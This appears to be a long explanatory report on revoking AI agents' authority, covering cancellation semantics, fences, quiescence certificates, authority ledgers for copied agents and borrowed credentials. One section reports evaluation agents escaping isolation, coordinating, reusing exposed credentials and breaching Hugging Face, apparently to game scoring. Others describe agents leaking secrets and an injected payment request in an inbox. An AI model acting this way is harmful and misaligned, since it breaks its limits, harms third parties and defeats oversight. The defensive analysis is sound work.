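MCP handles longer jobs as tasks, whose status the client (the program that requested the work) can check. Under the experimental rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a server that accepted a cancellation had to mark the task "cancelled" before replying, and the task kept that status "even if execution continues to completion or fails". The shop could therefore have delivered the gloves even though the task was marked "cancelled".

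*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) moved tasks out of the core Model Context Protocol and revised the rules. The protocol's current *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation but not to stop the work. The task may remain "working" after the acknowledgement and may end as "completed" if the work finishes first.

The new rules guarantee less, but they allow a more accurate record because a job that finished despite the cancellation can show as finished. But they also let the client delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. A company withdrawing an agent should instead keep the task's ID and keep checking until the task reaches a final status. It may have limited time to check, because the server can delete a task once the task's time limit has passed.

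The A2A specification describes cancellation as an attempt whose "success is not guaranteed". *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the caller gets a task ID and a series of statuses, but has no access to the other agent's tools, memory or plan. "Canceled" is a final status in A2A, but it applies only to the task that the caller can see. If the other agent had already asked a warehouse to pack the gloves, the caller might not know about that request.

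These rules are reasonable, because a server may be unable to take back what it has already sent. Ordinary cloud services have the same limit. Google Cloud's *Method* describes cancelling a long-running operation as a best effort and points to a separate query to check whether the operation finished anyway. The acknowledgement of a cancellation request is misleading only when a company treats it as proof that the work has stopped.

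### Fences

A **fence** is a check at the point where an action takes effect. It refuses requests made under authority that the principal has replaced or withdrawn, even if the service had already queued the work.

The usual method comes from distributed systems, where programs on different computers take turns using a shared resource. Hazelcast, which makes software for storing data across many computers, gives an example in its documentation. Client 1 acquires a lock and receives the number 1. It then freezes for so long that it loses the lock, and client 2 acquires the lock with a higher number. When client 1 resumes and tries to write, the resource rejects the write because a newer number is already in use.

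The same method works for grants of authority. The company gives each new grant a higher number, and every order carries the number of the grant behind it. The shop stores the lowest number it will accept and never lowers it. Suppose the purchasing agent works under grant 7:

| Time | Event | Lowest number accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent schedules the glove order, marked 7 | 7 | The shop queues it |
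| Wednesday, 10:00 | The company withdraws grant 7 in its own records | 7 | Nothing changes at the shop |
| Wednesday, 10:05 | An order for pipettes arrives, marked 7 | 7 | The shop accepts it |
| Wednesday, 10:10 | The company tells the shop to refuse numbers below 8 | 8 | The fence is in place |
| Wednesday, 10:15 | A sub-agent orders solvent, marked 7 | 8 | The shop refuses |
| Next Monday | The glove order comes due, marked 7 | 8 | The shop refuses |
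| Next Tuesday | A colleague's new agent orders gloves, marked 8 | 8 | The shop accepts |

The pipette order went through because the company had changed only its own records. In Hazelcast's example, client 2 sends the resource the higher number. If a company revokes an agent's authority without replacing the agent, though, no new agent sends an order marked 8, so the company has to send the new minimum itself.

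The main advantage is that nobody needs a list of the outstanding orders. A single number blocks every order made under grant 7, including those a sub-agent creates later and those nobody recorded. Unlike token expiry and heartbeats, the fence doesn't depend on accurate clocks once it is in place.

A fence works only if the shop compares the numbers when it confirms the purchase. If it compares them only when it queues the order, the order for the gloves will still go through. The check and the purchase also have to form a single step, or the new minimum could arrive between them. To prevent this, Zhan and colleagues' gateway holds the lock that a stop command needs while it checks an action and commits to it, so the command can't take effect between the two.

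The agent must also be unable to change the number, which the issuer can ensure by signing it. Purchasing and finance need separate sequences of numbers, because if they shared one, withdrawing a purchasing grant could also block finance's work.

### Withdrawing one authority at every service

One fence protects one service, but the purchasing agent deals with several services and has two sub-agents. In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a protocol for withdrawing an authority everywhere and certifying that no further action can take effect under it. They call this state **root-scoped authorization quiescence**. The **root** is the source of the authority, here the purchasing department. In this state, the agents may still be running under someone else's authority. The number in the fence example corresponds to what Zhu and Wang call an **epoch**.

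The protocol has six main steps:

1. **Retire the current epoch.** In a single entry in a permanent ledger, the company retires epoch 7 and moves to epoch 8. The same entry fixes the list of services to cover and the list of messages in transit. Moving to epoch 8 doesn't authorise anybody, so a replacement agent needs a new grant.
2. **Stop new grants.** The issuer now refuses to create, pass on, reactivate or widen any authority under epoch 7. Orders already made under epoch 7 can still take effect.
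3. **Install a fence at each service.** After its fence is in place, a service refuses everything from epoch 7. For each relevant order it accepted earlier, it signs a receipt showing that the order came before the fence.
4. **Account for every message in transit.** Each message has its own ID and needs exactly one recorded ending. Either the receiving service accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that the system enforces.
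5. **Move or close shared work.** A job may continue only if another authorisation is enough to support it and the system formally moves the job to that authorisation.
6. **Combine the evidence.** Each service signs a report. A verifier checks that the reports concern the same withdrawal and cover every service on the list, and only then issues a certificate.

The services can install their fences at different times. Each one uses its own log to decide whether an order came before or after its fence, so nobody has to compare clocks at different companies. The pipette order at 10:05 came after the withdrawal but before the shop's fence, so it counts as accepted and the shop has to provide a receipt for it.

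**Messages in transit.** Suppose a sub-agent's server reports that its outbox is empty and then sends an order. The shop reports that its inbox is empty just before the order arrives. Both reports were true, but combining them would give the false impression that no work remained. The protocol therefore requires three sets of message IDs to match:

**sent before the withdrawal = listed at the withdrawal = accounted for afterwards**

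Comparing totals would not be enough. If one message disappeared and another arrived twice, the totals could still agree.

If every service had a working fence, a late message couldn't cause a new purchase. The accounting would still show what services accepted before their fences went up, and whether any message went to a service missing from the company's list.

Deciding which sub-agents keep their authority leaves open what happens to jobs they have already started. For example, the budget checker may be halfway through a job that purchasing and finance each authorised independently when purchasing withdraws its authorisation.

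In Zhu and Wang's system, a record shows which authorisation each job is using and which others would be sufficient. To move the budget checker from purchasing's authorisation to finance's, the system must repeat the authorisation decision under finance's current epoch, not just change the label. It then switches the job over in one step, without changing the remaining work or widening its effects, and issues a single-use receipt.

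The outcome depends on how the two authorisations combine:

- {purchasing}, {finance}: either department's authorisation is sufficient, so the job can move to finance.
- {purchasing, finance}: the job needs both, so it cannot continue after purchasing withdraws.

This covers the payment that needs two departments' approval, which Liu and colleagues' any-path formula would wrongly allow to continue.

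### Why the certificate should be reliable

Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, the verifier cannot issue a false certificate. Their core argument is by contradiction. Suppose an order under epoch 7 took effect after its service had installed a fence. By assumption, every such order passes through a service on the list, and the order comes after the fence in that service's log. The fence would then have blocked the order, so it could not have taken effect.

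Every order that a service accepted before the fence needs a receipt, and the verifier withholds the certificate if any receipt is missing. The issuer stopped creating authority under epoch 7 when the company retired that epoch, so nobody can create more.

The proof's assumptions are hard to meet. The list of services must be complete, every relevant action must pass through a working fence, and the ledger and fences must survive crashes. The services' reports must also be true, so the proof no longer applies if a supplier signs a false one.

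### The three verdicts

The verifier can reach three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete and no action can still take effect under the old authority | The shop has a fence, and every order and message has a recorded ending |
| Not-Quiescent | There is evidence of work that could still take effect, or of an order that got past a fence | The shop reports that the glove order is still open |
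| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory, but there is no proof of remaining work | The shop doesn't respond |

If the shop reports an open order and the freight service doesn't respond, the verdict is Not-Quiescent, because a known problem at one service determines the verdict even when evidence from another is missing.

The other two verdicts do not change to Quiescent just because a time limit has passed, the verifier has run out of retries, most services agree, or the agent reports that it has stopped. A shop that has dropped the glove order and a shop that is holding it until Monday may both be silent on Friday, and the company cannot tell them apart by waiting until Saturday.

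A deadline can still count as evidence if the service enforces it. If the shop refuses any queued order more than 14 days old, the company knows the glove order cannot go through after that. A timeout in the company's own software shows only how long the company waited.

The drawback of this caution is that a service that never responds can prevent the company from ever getting a certificate. The company can still limit the damage, for example by blocking payments to the supplier, but the verdict stays Indeterminate. That seems right, because people will use the certificate to decide whether they can stop watching an agent.

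### What the tests showed

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the protocol and ran 17 test cases. In the most important cases, which compared cancellation with fences, a worker program first confirmed that it had scheduled an action. The testers then retired the epoch and installed a fence in some of the cases. Next, they sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged before attempting the action anyway.

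| What the testers did besides cancelling | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | The service accepted it both times |
| Retired the epoch | 1 | The service accepted it |
| Retired the epoch and installed a fence | 2 | The service refused it both times |
| Did the same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | The service refused it |
| Did the same while another process held an outdated copy of the ledger | 1 | The service refused it |

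The order of events was the same in the first three rows, so the fence explains the difference between acceptance and refusal. In the second row, retiring the epoch prevented new grants but didn't stop an action the worker had already scheduled.

Other cases covered missing evidence, shared work and messages in transit. In one case, the service accepted one action before the withdrawal and another between the withdrawal and the fence. The verifier issued a certificate only after it had receipts for both actions. In two cases with missing evidence, the verdict stayed Indeterminate.

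All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance, and a separately written checker gave the same result for the record, or trace, of each run. The testers then altered traces in 44 ways, such as making a message appear to have been sent after the withdrawal, and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have exposed the changes. The checker rejected all 44 altered traces.

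The "service" was a local program, not a real provider, and the actions were records that it accepted or refused, with no network requests or payments. The results are good evidence that the software follows its design, and they show why a fence is necessary. They don't show how often a company could obtain a certificate in practice.

That depends largely on what providers offer. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a service's acknowledgement of an MCP or A2A cancellation isn't enough evidence. The service must also provide a fence and show what happened to the work, including any it passed on to others.

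### Completed actions and services that give no evidence

A certificate doesn't reverse anything that has already taken effect. The company still has to pay for the pipettes unless the supplier agrees to cancel the order. A fence also can't make an agent or a supplier forget information it has received.

Whether the glove order counts as completed depends on how the shop works. Zhu and Wang treat an action as completed once the service has made its last decision on whether to authorise it. If the shop checks again before confirming the purchase next Monday, a fence installed on Wednesday will stop it. If the shop made its final decision when the agent placed the order, the fence comes too late, even though nothing has shipped. The company then has to cancel the order in the ordinary way or return the gloves.

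The agent may be unable to cancel its outstanding orders after its authority is withdrawn, because a fence that blocks its new orders could also block cancellations. Zhu and Wang treat reversing an action as separate work that needs its own authorisation. The company should therefore authorise a person or another agent to deal with outstanding orders before it installs the fence.

Some services offer no way to check for unfinished work, no fence, no enforced deadline and no reliable receipt. No protocol can establish that such a service has finished, because its responses may look the same whether or not an order is still waiting. If the freight service is one of these, replacing its shared key would block new requests made with the old one, but the company still wouldn't know whether the agent had already booked a collection for next week.

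A service missing from the list is more dangerous, because the verifier won't detect that any evidence is absent. If the agent had opened an unrecorded account with a second supplier, the verifier could issue a certificate while an order was still pending there. This risk is realistic because few organisations keep a real-time registry of their agents, let alone of every service those agents use.

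## New versions, copies and restored backups of an agent

The purchasing agent may change a lot in the year before its creator leaves. The model's provider releases a new version, someone edits the prompt, the agent saves notes about suppliers, and IT makes a test copy and nightly backups. After each change, the company may no longer be sure that the agent using the credentials is the one it authorised.

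An issuer can tie a credential only to something that software can check. There are five obvious choices, and with each of them the credential can pass to a successor that nobody authorised:

- **The running process.** Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe a coding agent that a user authorised to find out why a test failed. During the same session, it saves untrusted output from a tool as a permanent rule and replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network. The credential still works, although the user never evaluated an agent with that rule or that routine.
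- **The model weights** (the numbers that make up a trained model). Another team could run the same model with a prompt for paying invoices, and its agent would qualify for the purchasing agent's credential.
- **The prompt and tools.** Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, lists an attack in which someone replaces the approved model with a retrained variant. A check of the prompt and tools alone would find nothing wrong.
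- **The stored memory.** Suppose the agent identifies itself with a secret saved in its memory. A developer who loads that memory into a test agent gives the test agent the same identity.
- **The account.** Under *WAG* (2026), a draft standard whose name stands for Workload Authorization Grant, a service decides once to trust a platform that hosts agents. It then accepts each agent on first contact, without registering it. If the service checks only that an agent comes from the company's account, it will also accept one that somebody creates there after the purchasing agent has gone.

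Zhang and Zhang define the agent as the model plus everything around it that shapes its actions, including its instructions, memory and tools. This definition closes most of the gaps, but an agent that saves a note after every order would change several times a day, because its memory is part of the agent.

### Sharing one grant among all versions

Checking each new version separately doesn't limit what all the versions can do together. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, an October 2026 paper by Zhu and Wang, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two modified copies. Each copy passes the check and receives the original's limit, so together they can spend 200.

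Zhu and Wang therefore separate an agent's authority from its software. Each version or copy that goes into service is a separate holder of authority, called a **generation**. Its identifier is a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its configuration, its ancestors, the original grant and a sequence number that the system never reuses, so even identical copies have different identifiers. The configuration covers the code, the choice of model, the skills and the rules for memory, but not the memory's contents.

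A ledger outside the agents' control records how much authority each generation holds. Every purchase has to pass through a broker, a program that checks the ledger first. For a budget, the main rule is:

**spent by all generations + left to active generations ≤ original grant**

A second limit caps how much authority can be active at once, and it stays in force even if the company later issues a new grant. The ledger handles changes as follows:

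- **Replacement.** The ledger disables the old version and activates the new one in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both working. The new version receives at most what the old one had left.
- **Forking.** The ledger disables the original and activates two or more copies. Their budgets add up to at most what the original had left.
- **Rollback.** Restoring old software creates a new generation, which needs new approval. It receives at most what the version it replaces had left, whatever the backup shows.
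- **Revocation.** If the company revokes one generation's authority, the broker refuses every later request from its descendants, including any that were offline at the time. Merely replacing a version doesn't have this effect.

A version of an agent can't approve its own successor. The approval has to come from someone outside the control of whoever proposed the change. A second name for the same controller doesn't meet this requirement.

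### An agent copied and then restored

Suppose agent A may spend €10,000 in total, and IT backs A up before it buys anything. After A has spent €3,000, the company splits A's work between B, which orders consumables, and C, which orders equipment. B later starts ordering the wrong goods, so the company replaces B with D, an agent restored from A's backup.

| Event | Spent so far | Left to active generations |
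|---|---|---|
| A starts work | €0 | A: €10,000 |
| A spends €3,000 | €3,000 | A: €7,000 |
| B and C replace A | €3,000 | B: €4,000; C: €3,000 |
| B spends €2,500 and C spends €1,000 | €6,500 | B: €1,500; C: €2,000 |
| D replaces B | €6,500 | D: €1,500; C: €2,000 |

The two amounts add up to €10,000 in every row. If each copy had instead kept A's remaining €7,000 and the backup had restored the original limit, C could still spend €6,000 and D €10,000. Total spending could then reach €22,500.

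D runs A's old software, which could order equipment, but the broker gives D only B's permission to order consumables. If the company revokes A's authority, C and D both stop, because A is an ancestor of both.

The rules make some ordinary changes awkward. In the version that Zhu and Wang tested, two active generations can't hold the same permission, so the company couldn't run two identical agents that both order consumables. The mathematical model allows this if the grant provides for two holders. If C retires with €2,000 unspent, D can't take over the money, because authority passes only from a generation to its direct successors. The company would need a new grant, which it can issue only after disabling D as well.

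D's memory also dates from before A's first purchase, so D may order goods that A has already bought. The ledger won't charge twice for the same request number, but if D uses a new number, the broker will treat the request as a new order. The budget doesn't prevent such mistakes, but it limits their cost to €1,500.

### What the proofs and tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove that spending and permissions stay within the original grant, that forking adds no authority and that revocation reaches every descendant. They also prove that two versions never overlap during a handover, that a rollback can't restore old authority and that an agent can't approve itself.

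A purchase moves money in the budget from "left" to "spent", and a replacement, fork or rollback passes on at most what was left. None of these steps can increase the sum of "left" and "spent", so it never exceeds the grant. After a rollback, D's new sequence number gives it a different identifier from A's. A's old approvals name A's identifier, so D can't use them.

These results depend on ten assumptions, including that every relevant action passes through the broker, every generation is in the ledger, and nobody restores the ledger to an earlier state. If IT restored the ledger together with the agents after a disaster, money already spent would become available again and revoked generations could regain their authority. A refresh token that works directly at the supplier's shop also defeats the scheme, because orders made with it don't pass through the broker.

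The main test had 32 cases, of which the system should have allowed 14 and refused 18. Zhu and Wang compared their rules with four simpler ones:

| Rule | Cases decided correctly | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Access continues as long as the session does | 14 | Allowed all 18 cases it should have refused |
| Any change to the agent ends its access | 18 | Refused all 14 legitimate cases |
| Each new version must stay within its predecessor's limit | 29 | Missed copying and two cases of inherited authority |
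| Revocation follows the chain of delegation | 23 | Mostly missed changes that weakened the controls on the agent; also missed copying, overlap between versions and rollback |
| The full set of rules | 32 | None |

The same researchers chose the cases and the right answers, so the perfect score shows only that the software follows its design. The simpler rules were also the researchers' own simplified versions, not real products. The three cases that the third rule missed are the most useful result, because they show what checking one version at a time misses.

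The researchers also shut down the program at 16 points during a replacement. Every time, the ledger recovered to its state before or after the handover, and never had both versions active. They also applied the system to two public projects for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, the broker accepted an action from the new version and refused one from the old version. The Darwin Gödel Machine test involved one scripted edit, not the project's full process of repeated self-modification. The prototype doesn't verify the identity of whoever sends it an approval, which a real deployment would have to do.

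### Tying a token to a hash of the configuration

Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, proposes tokens that work only for an agent with an approved configuration. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.) He submitted the design to the IETF as an individual draft, *Secure Intent Protocol* (2025). The June 2026 revision, *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2026), describes the following procedure:

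1. The company registers the agent's name, system prompt, tool definitions and settings, such as the name of its model. The authorisation server stores a hash of them.
2. When the agent needs a token, a library running in the same program recalculates the hash and sends it to the server.
3. The server compares it with the latest registration and refuses to issue a token if the two differ.
4. If they match, the server issues a token that contains the hash and the agent's public key.

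Checking a hash of the agent's configuration detects an edited prompt, a new tool or a different model name, but only at the next token request. In the draft's example, tokens last five minutes, so a changed agent could keep working for up to that long. The hash doesn't cover the agent's memory or, by default, the code behind its tools. It also stays the same if a provider changes a model without renaming it.

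An exact copy of an agent has the same hash as the original, so Goswami also requires the application's ordinary credentials and a secret key. The server must refuse to register the same hash twice, but this doesn't prevent copying, because the hash includes the agent's name and a renamed copy therefore has a different hash. A tampered library could also send the approved hash for a changed agent.

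Even a harmless update, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt, changes the hash, and the agent can't get a token until the company registers it again. The draft warns that differences in line endings between Windows and Unix can also cause a mismatch. It also gives two inconsistent ways to compute the hash. The written instructions label the prompt `prompt_template`, while the sample code labels it `prompt`, so a client that follows one and a server that follows the other will compute different hashes.

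Restoring a backup may be even harder. The old version's hash no longer matches the latest registration, so the server refuses to issue it a token. If the server has kept the earlier registration, it must also refuse to register the old version again, because that hash is already on file. Under a literal reading of the draft, the company would then have to make a trivial change to the old version before using it.

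Goswami reports that a prototype blocked every attack in a test with four agents that repair software flaws, but leaves the full results for a later paper.

### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a protected part of the processor hashes the software and signs the result with a key that stays in the hardware. A service can then check the software without relying on a library that the agent's operator might have altered. The check can also reveal a swapped model if the hash covers the weights.

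Attestation can miss tools that an agent adds while running. Zhou notes that the program file doesn't change when an agent finds a new tool through MCP. He therefore proposes a certificate containing a hash of the agent's tools and permissions, which the service checks at each access request. He leaves out the agent's memory because it changes with every interaction.

| Change | Agentic JWT | Zhou's tool hash | Hardware attestation |
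|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Detected at the next token request | Detected at the next request for access | Missed if the agent adds it while running |
| New code behind a tool | Detected only with an optional setting | Detected if the source code is open | Detected if the hash covers that code |
| Different model under the same name | Missed | Missed | Detected if the hash covers the weights |
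| Altered memory | Missed | Missed | Missed unless the hash covers it |
| Exact copy | Same hash | Same hash | Same hash on another approved machine |

A key kept in hardware can distinguish the original agent from an exact copy. *Agent Authenticator* combines such keys with attestation of the agent's environment. A backup doesn't contain the key, so an agent restored on another machine needs a new credential. This protects the company if someone steals the backup, but delays recovery if the original machine breaks down. An old version of the agent restored on the original machine may still be able to use the key.

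If attestation isn't available, Zhou suggests repeating recorded requests and comparing the answers. If a substitute model gives noticeably different answers to a share ε of requests, it passes *n* random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A substitute that differs on 3% of requests has just under a 5% chance of passing 100 checks. However, a legitimate model may not repeat its own answers exactly. Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in consistency across nine models, so the method will work much better for some than for others.

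### When a change should require new authorisation

If every change requires new authorisation, long jobs will stop often. The purchasing agent might be halfway through comparing forty quotes when the provider updates its model at midnight, and nobody can approve the new version until morning. But if no change requires new authorisation, the agent keeps its access even after text from a supplier's quote has put a false rule in its memory.

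Zhang and Zhang propose that the principal decide two things in advance. The **transition envelope** lists the kinds of change that the grant survives, and any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next action. The **effect ceiling**, *B*, is the most that the agent may ever do under the grant. At time *t*, its active authority is:

***P*(*t*) = *P*ₚᵣₒₚ(*t*) ∩ *B***

The system running the agent proposes the authority *P*ₚᵣₒₚ(*t*). This authority can shrink freely, but it can grow only if the agent meets conditions set in the grant, such as passing a test. No test result can raise *B*, because the agent may have produced the result itself.

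For the purchasing agent, the company might choose these rules:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent saves a note about delivery times | Continue |
| Text from a supplier's quote becomes a permanent rule | Review it before the next large order |
| The same provider makes a minor update to the model | Continue |
| The company switches to another provider's model | Suspend the grant |
| The agent gains a payment tool | Require a new grant if payments are outside the ceiling |
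| The agent moves from comparing quotes to placing orders | Check that the grant covers ordering |

In the last case, the agent's software hasn't changed, so neither a configuration hash nor attestation would detect anything. But its next action now has different consequences, and the company may have meant to authorise only the comparison.

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if an outside monitor checks every relevant action and no action does more than the monitor approved. They report no experiments, so it isn't known how often their rules would interrupt legitimate work. They also leave open how to share authority among copies, the problem the ledger addresses.

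A company could use both the envelope, to determine which updates need a new grant, and the ledger, to transfer authority to the new version. The old version could keep placing orders while someone reviewed the new one. It would have to stop only once the ledger reserved its remaining budget for the handover.

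## Agents that use someone else's credentials

The freight service has no record of the purchasing agent, only of the stock-control script's API key, which the agent and the invoicing script also use. The controls described so far act on things that belong to the agent, such as its tokens, delegations or grant number. None of these appears in the request when the agent books a collection with the freight key.

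A dismissed employee may still be able to log in with a colleague's password, and US courts have treated doing so as a crime. An agent whose authority has been withdrawn can similarly use someone else's key, but without intending to evade the withdrawal, because the key may be in the configuration file it has always used.

### Why the service's decision stays the same

Call the withdrawn agent A, and the program whose credential it uses B. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

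1. A service decides from the request, *q*, and its own records, *R*. Its decision is some function *f*(*q*, *R*).
2. Withdrawing A changes only the records that name A, such as its registration and its tokens.
3. A borrowed credential names B. If nothing else in the request identifies A, the service consults only the records that name B.
4. Those records are the same before and after the withdrawal, so the service makes the same decision.

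Even if every service learned of the withdrawal within a second, the freight service would still accept the booking. A fence wouldn't stop it either, because a request sent as B counts as part of B's grant, which is still in force.

To change the outcome, a company has to make one of the premises false or stop the request from arriving. It can make premise 3 false by adding something to the request that identifies A, or premise 2 false by changing B's records as well as A's, usually by replacing B's credential.

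### Proof of possession, attestation and unusual behaviour

The freight service could require proof of possession by replacing its API key with a token tied to a secret key on the stock-control server. A copy of the token in the purchasing agent's configuration file would then be useless.

But an agent running on the same server may not need a copy of the secret key, because it may be able to get a signature from the software that holds the key. The freight service receives a valid signature from the right key and cannot tell which program requested it. *Agent Authenticator* proposes that the signing software refuse any program it didn't launch itself. However, the paper acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature, so the check depends on software that an administrator can defeat.

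*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes a general limitation of proof of possession. The method ties authority to an object that the sender controls, and whoever controls the object may use everything it permits, even if the original request was made under different authority.

Attestation adds evidence about the software that controls the key. This would expose a purchasing agent that had moved the stock-control script's credentials into its own environment. It doesn't help when the approved stock-control script sends the request on the agent's behalf, because the evidence about the script is correct. *Agent Authenticator* grades this evidence in four levels, and only the highest includes isolation of the agent's code from other software on the machine. A freight service that required the highest level could rule out interference from that other software, but the approved script could still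 accept a misleading message.

Looking for unusual behaviour is better in one respect, since it uses facts that aren't in the credential. The freight service might notice a new network address, a strange collection time or a sudden run of bookings. But the agent's bookings may look ordinary, because they come from the same company, are for the same warehouse, and were legitimate until last week.

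False alarms add to the problem. Suppose the key produces 1,000 bookings a month, of which 10 come from the withdrawn agent, and a detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest. It would flag about 28 bookings, of which only 8 would be the agent's. Someone would have to investigate all 28 before cancelling a key that two other programs need. Detection is still worth having, but it usually comes after some of the requests have succeeded.

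### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

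Nobody had withdrawn these agents' authority, so the incident doesn't test withdrawal directly. But the same argument applies, because the agents never had authority to enter Hugging Face's internal systems. The credentials they used were in the names of other people and Hugging Face's own services.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that there were 14 of these credentials and that the agent confirmed the accounts had write access. Over the next three days the agents combined exposed credentials with vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems to obtain its production credentials, including those for its private network, cloud services, code repositories and internal messaging.

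Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the intruder reached several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) and a limited set of internal datasets over a weekend. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

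Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals, detected the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR's reading of the agents' transcripts supports that date. A large share of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face also closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had taken and began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution.

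Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were, so it couldn't ask anyone to revoke their authority. The agents also had no accounts of their own to disable. Hugging Face ended their access by changing the records and credentials of its own services, as the argument implies it would have to. By the time OpenAI connected the incident to its evaluation, on 20 July, Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files.

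The incident also shows the importance of acting on warnings. OpenAI's security monitoring had raised an alert about an earlier run on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had taken over an internal server, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the evaluations two days later, and by 10 July agents were using credentials that belonged to people outside the company.

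Most of the details about how far the agents got come from OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and the extent of the compromise was outside their scope. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and describe those agents as often unreliable. Hugging Face calls the intrusion an attempt to cheat the evaluation in a passage from its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR broadly agrees, but thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scoring worked.

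The agents needed software flaws as well as credentials to get this far. Even so, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* singles out credentials and machine identities as what turns a foothold into a breach.

### How secrets spread between agents

An agent can find other people's credentials without searching the internet. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that many frameworks guide developers to keep API keys unencrypted in the running program's settings. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

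Agents may also disclose secrets they were supposed to keep. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, report Okta's tests of agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. In one test, an agent had to fill in a form on a mock website that asked for an email address. It entered its whole store of credentials, including passwords, an API key and an access token, although nobody had asked for them. The agent ran on a model designed to operate without the usual safeguards.

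Agents on mainstream models also disclosed secrets, under more demanding conditions. In two tests with Anthropic's Claude models, the testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the messaging account the user used to control the agent. One agent disclosed a Wi-Fi password and the other an OAuth token. In a separate test, an agent gave out a refresh token when asked, then warned the user to revoke it because sharing it in the chat was unsafe. Other agents refused, and one became so cautious that it wouldn't answer harmless questions about how it stored a token.

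Kirk and Daly describe individual cases and give no rates, so their tests can't show how often this happens, and newer models may behave differently. Even one case matters for revocation, because if the purchasing agent has ever repeated the freight key in a chat or a form, cancelling the agent's own access doesn't disable the copy. An agent that still has authority might also give its secrets to a withdrawn agent that asks for them.

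### The confused deputy

An agent whose authority has been withdrawn may not need any credential, because it can get another program to act for it. Suppose the stock-control script books a collection for every line in a shared shipping list. The purchasing agent no longer has the freight key, but it can still add a line to the list. The script then books that collection with its own valid key.

Security researchers call this the **confused deputy** problem, after a story in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, staff gave a compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics about its use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

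The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use for each file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

*Proof-of-Continuity* gives a formal definition. For a user *U*, a deputy *D* and an action *x*, a confused deputy occurs when all four of these hold:

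1. *U* has no permission for *x*.
2. *D* has permission for *x*.
3. *U* sends *D* a request.
4. *D* performs *x* as a consequence of the request.

Withdrawing an agent's authority can turn a legitimate workflow into a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to act for a requester that lacks it. For example, a purchasing agent adds lines to a shipping list, and a script books a collection for each one. This is legitimate while the agent is authorized. If the company withdraws the agent's authority but the agent can still add to the list, the script will still book the collections, because neither program has changed.

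The definition is too broad, however. When Hardy's compiler wrote to its statistics file, the user had no permission for that file either, so all four conditions held. But the compiler was doing what Tymshare intended. Many useful services take actions that their users couldn't take themselves, so a company has to decide which requests for such actions each deputy should accept, rather than forbid them all.

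Language models make this harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case where a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that it only had permission to read, and the sub-agent pays. The payment service can confirm the sub-agent's identity but can't detect that the payment exceeded what the user had authorised. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends them a prompt. A budget checker built on such a model might keep answering requests from the purchasing agent indefinitely.

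Hardy's remedy is capabilities. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use it instead of its own permission. Similarly, the purchasing agent would attach its own freight capability to each line in the shipping list. Once the company revoked that capability, the script's booking would fail.

This works only if the script never falls back on its own key and the agent cannot influence how the script uses its own capabilities. A line in the list such as "urgent, use the usual account" could bring the problem back. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate freedom from confused deputies to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can affect protected operations.

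### Giving each agent its own credential

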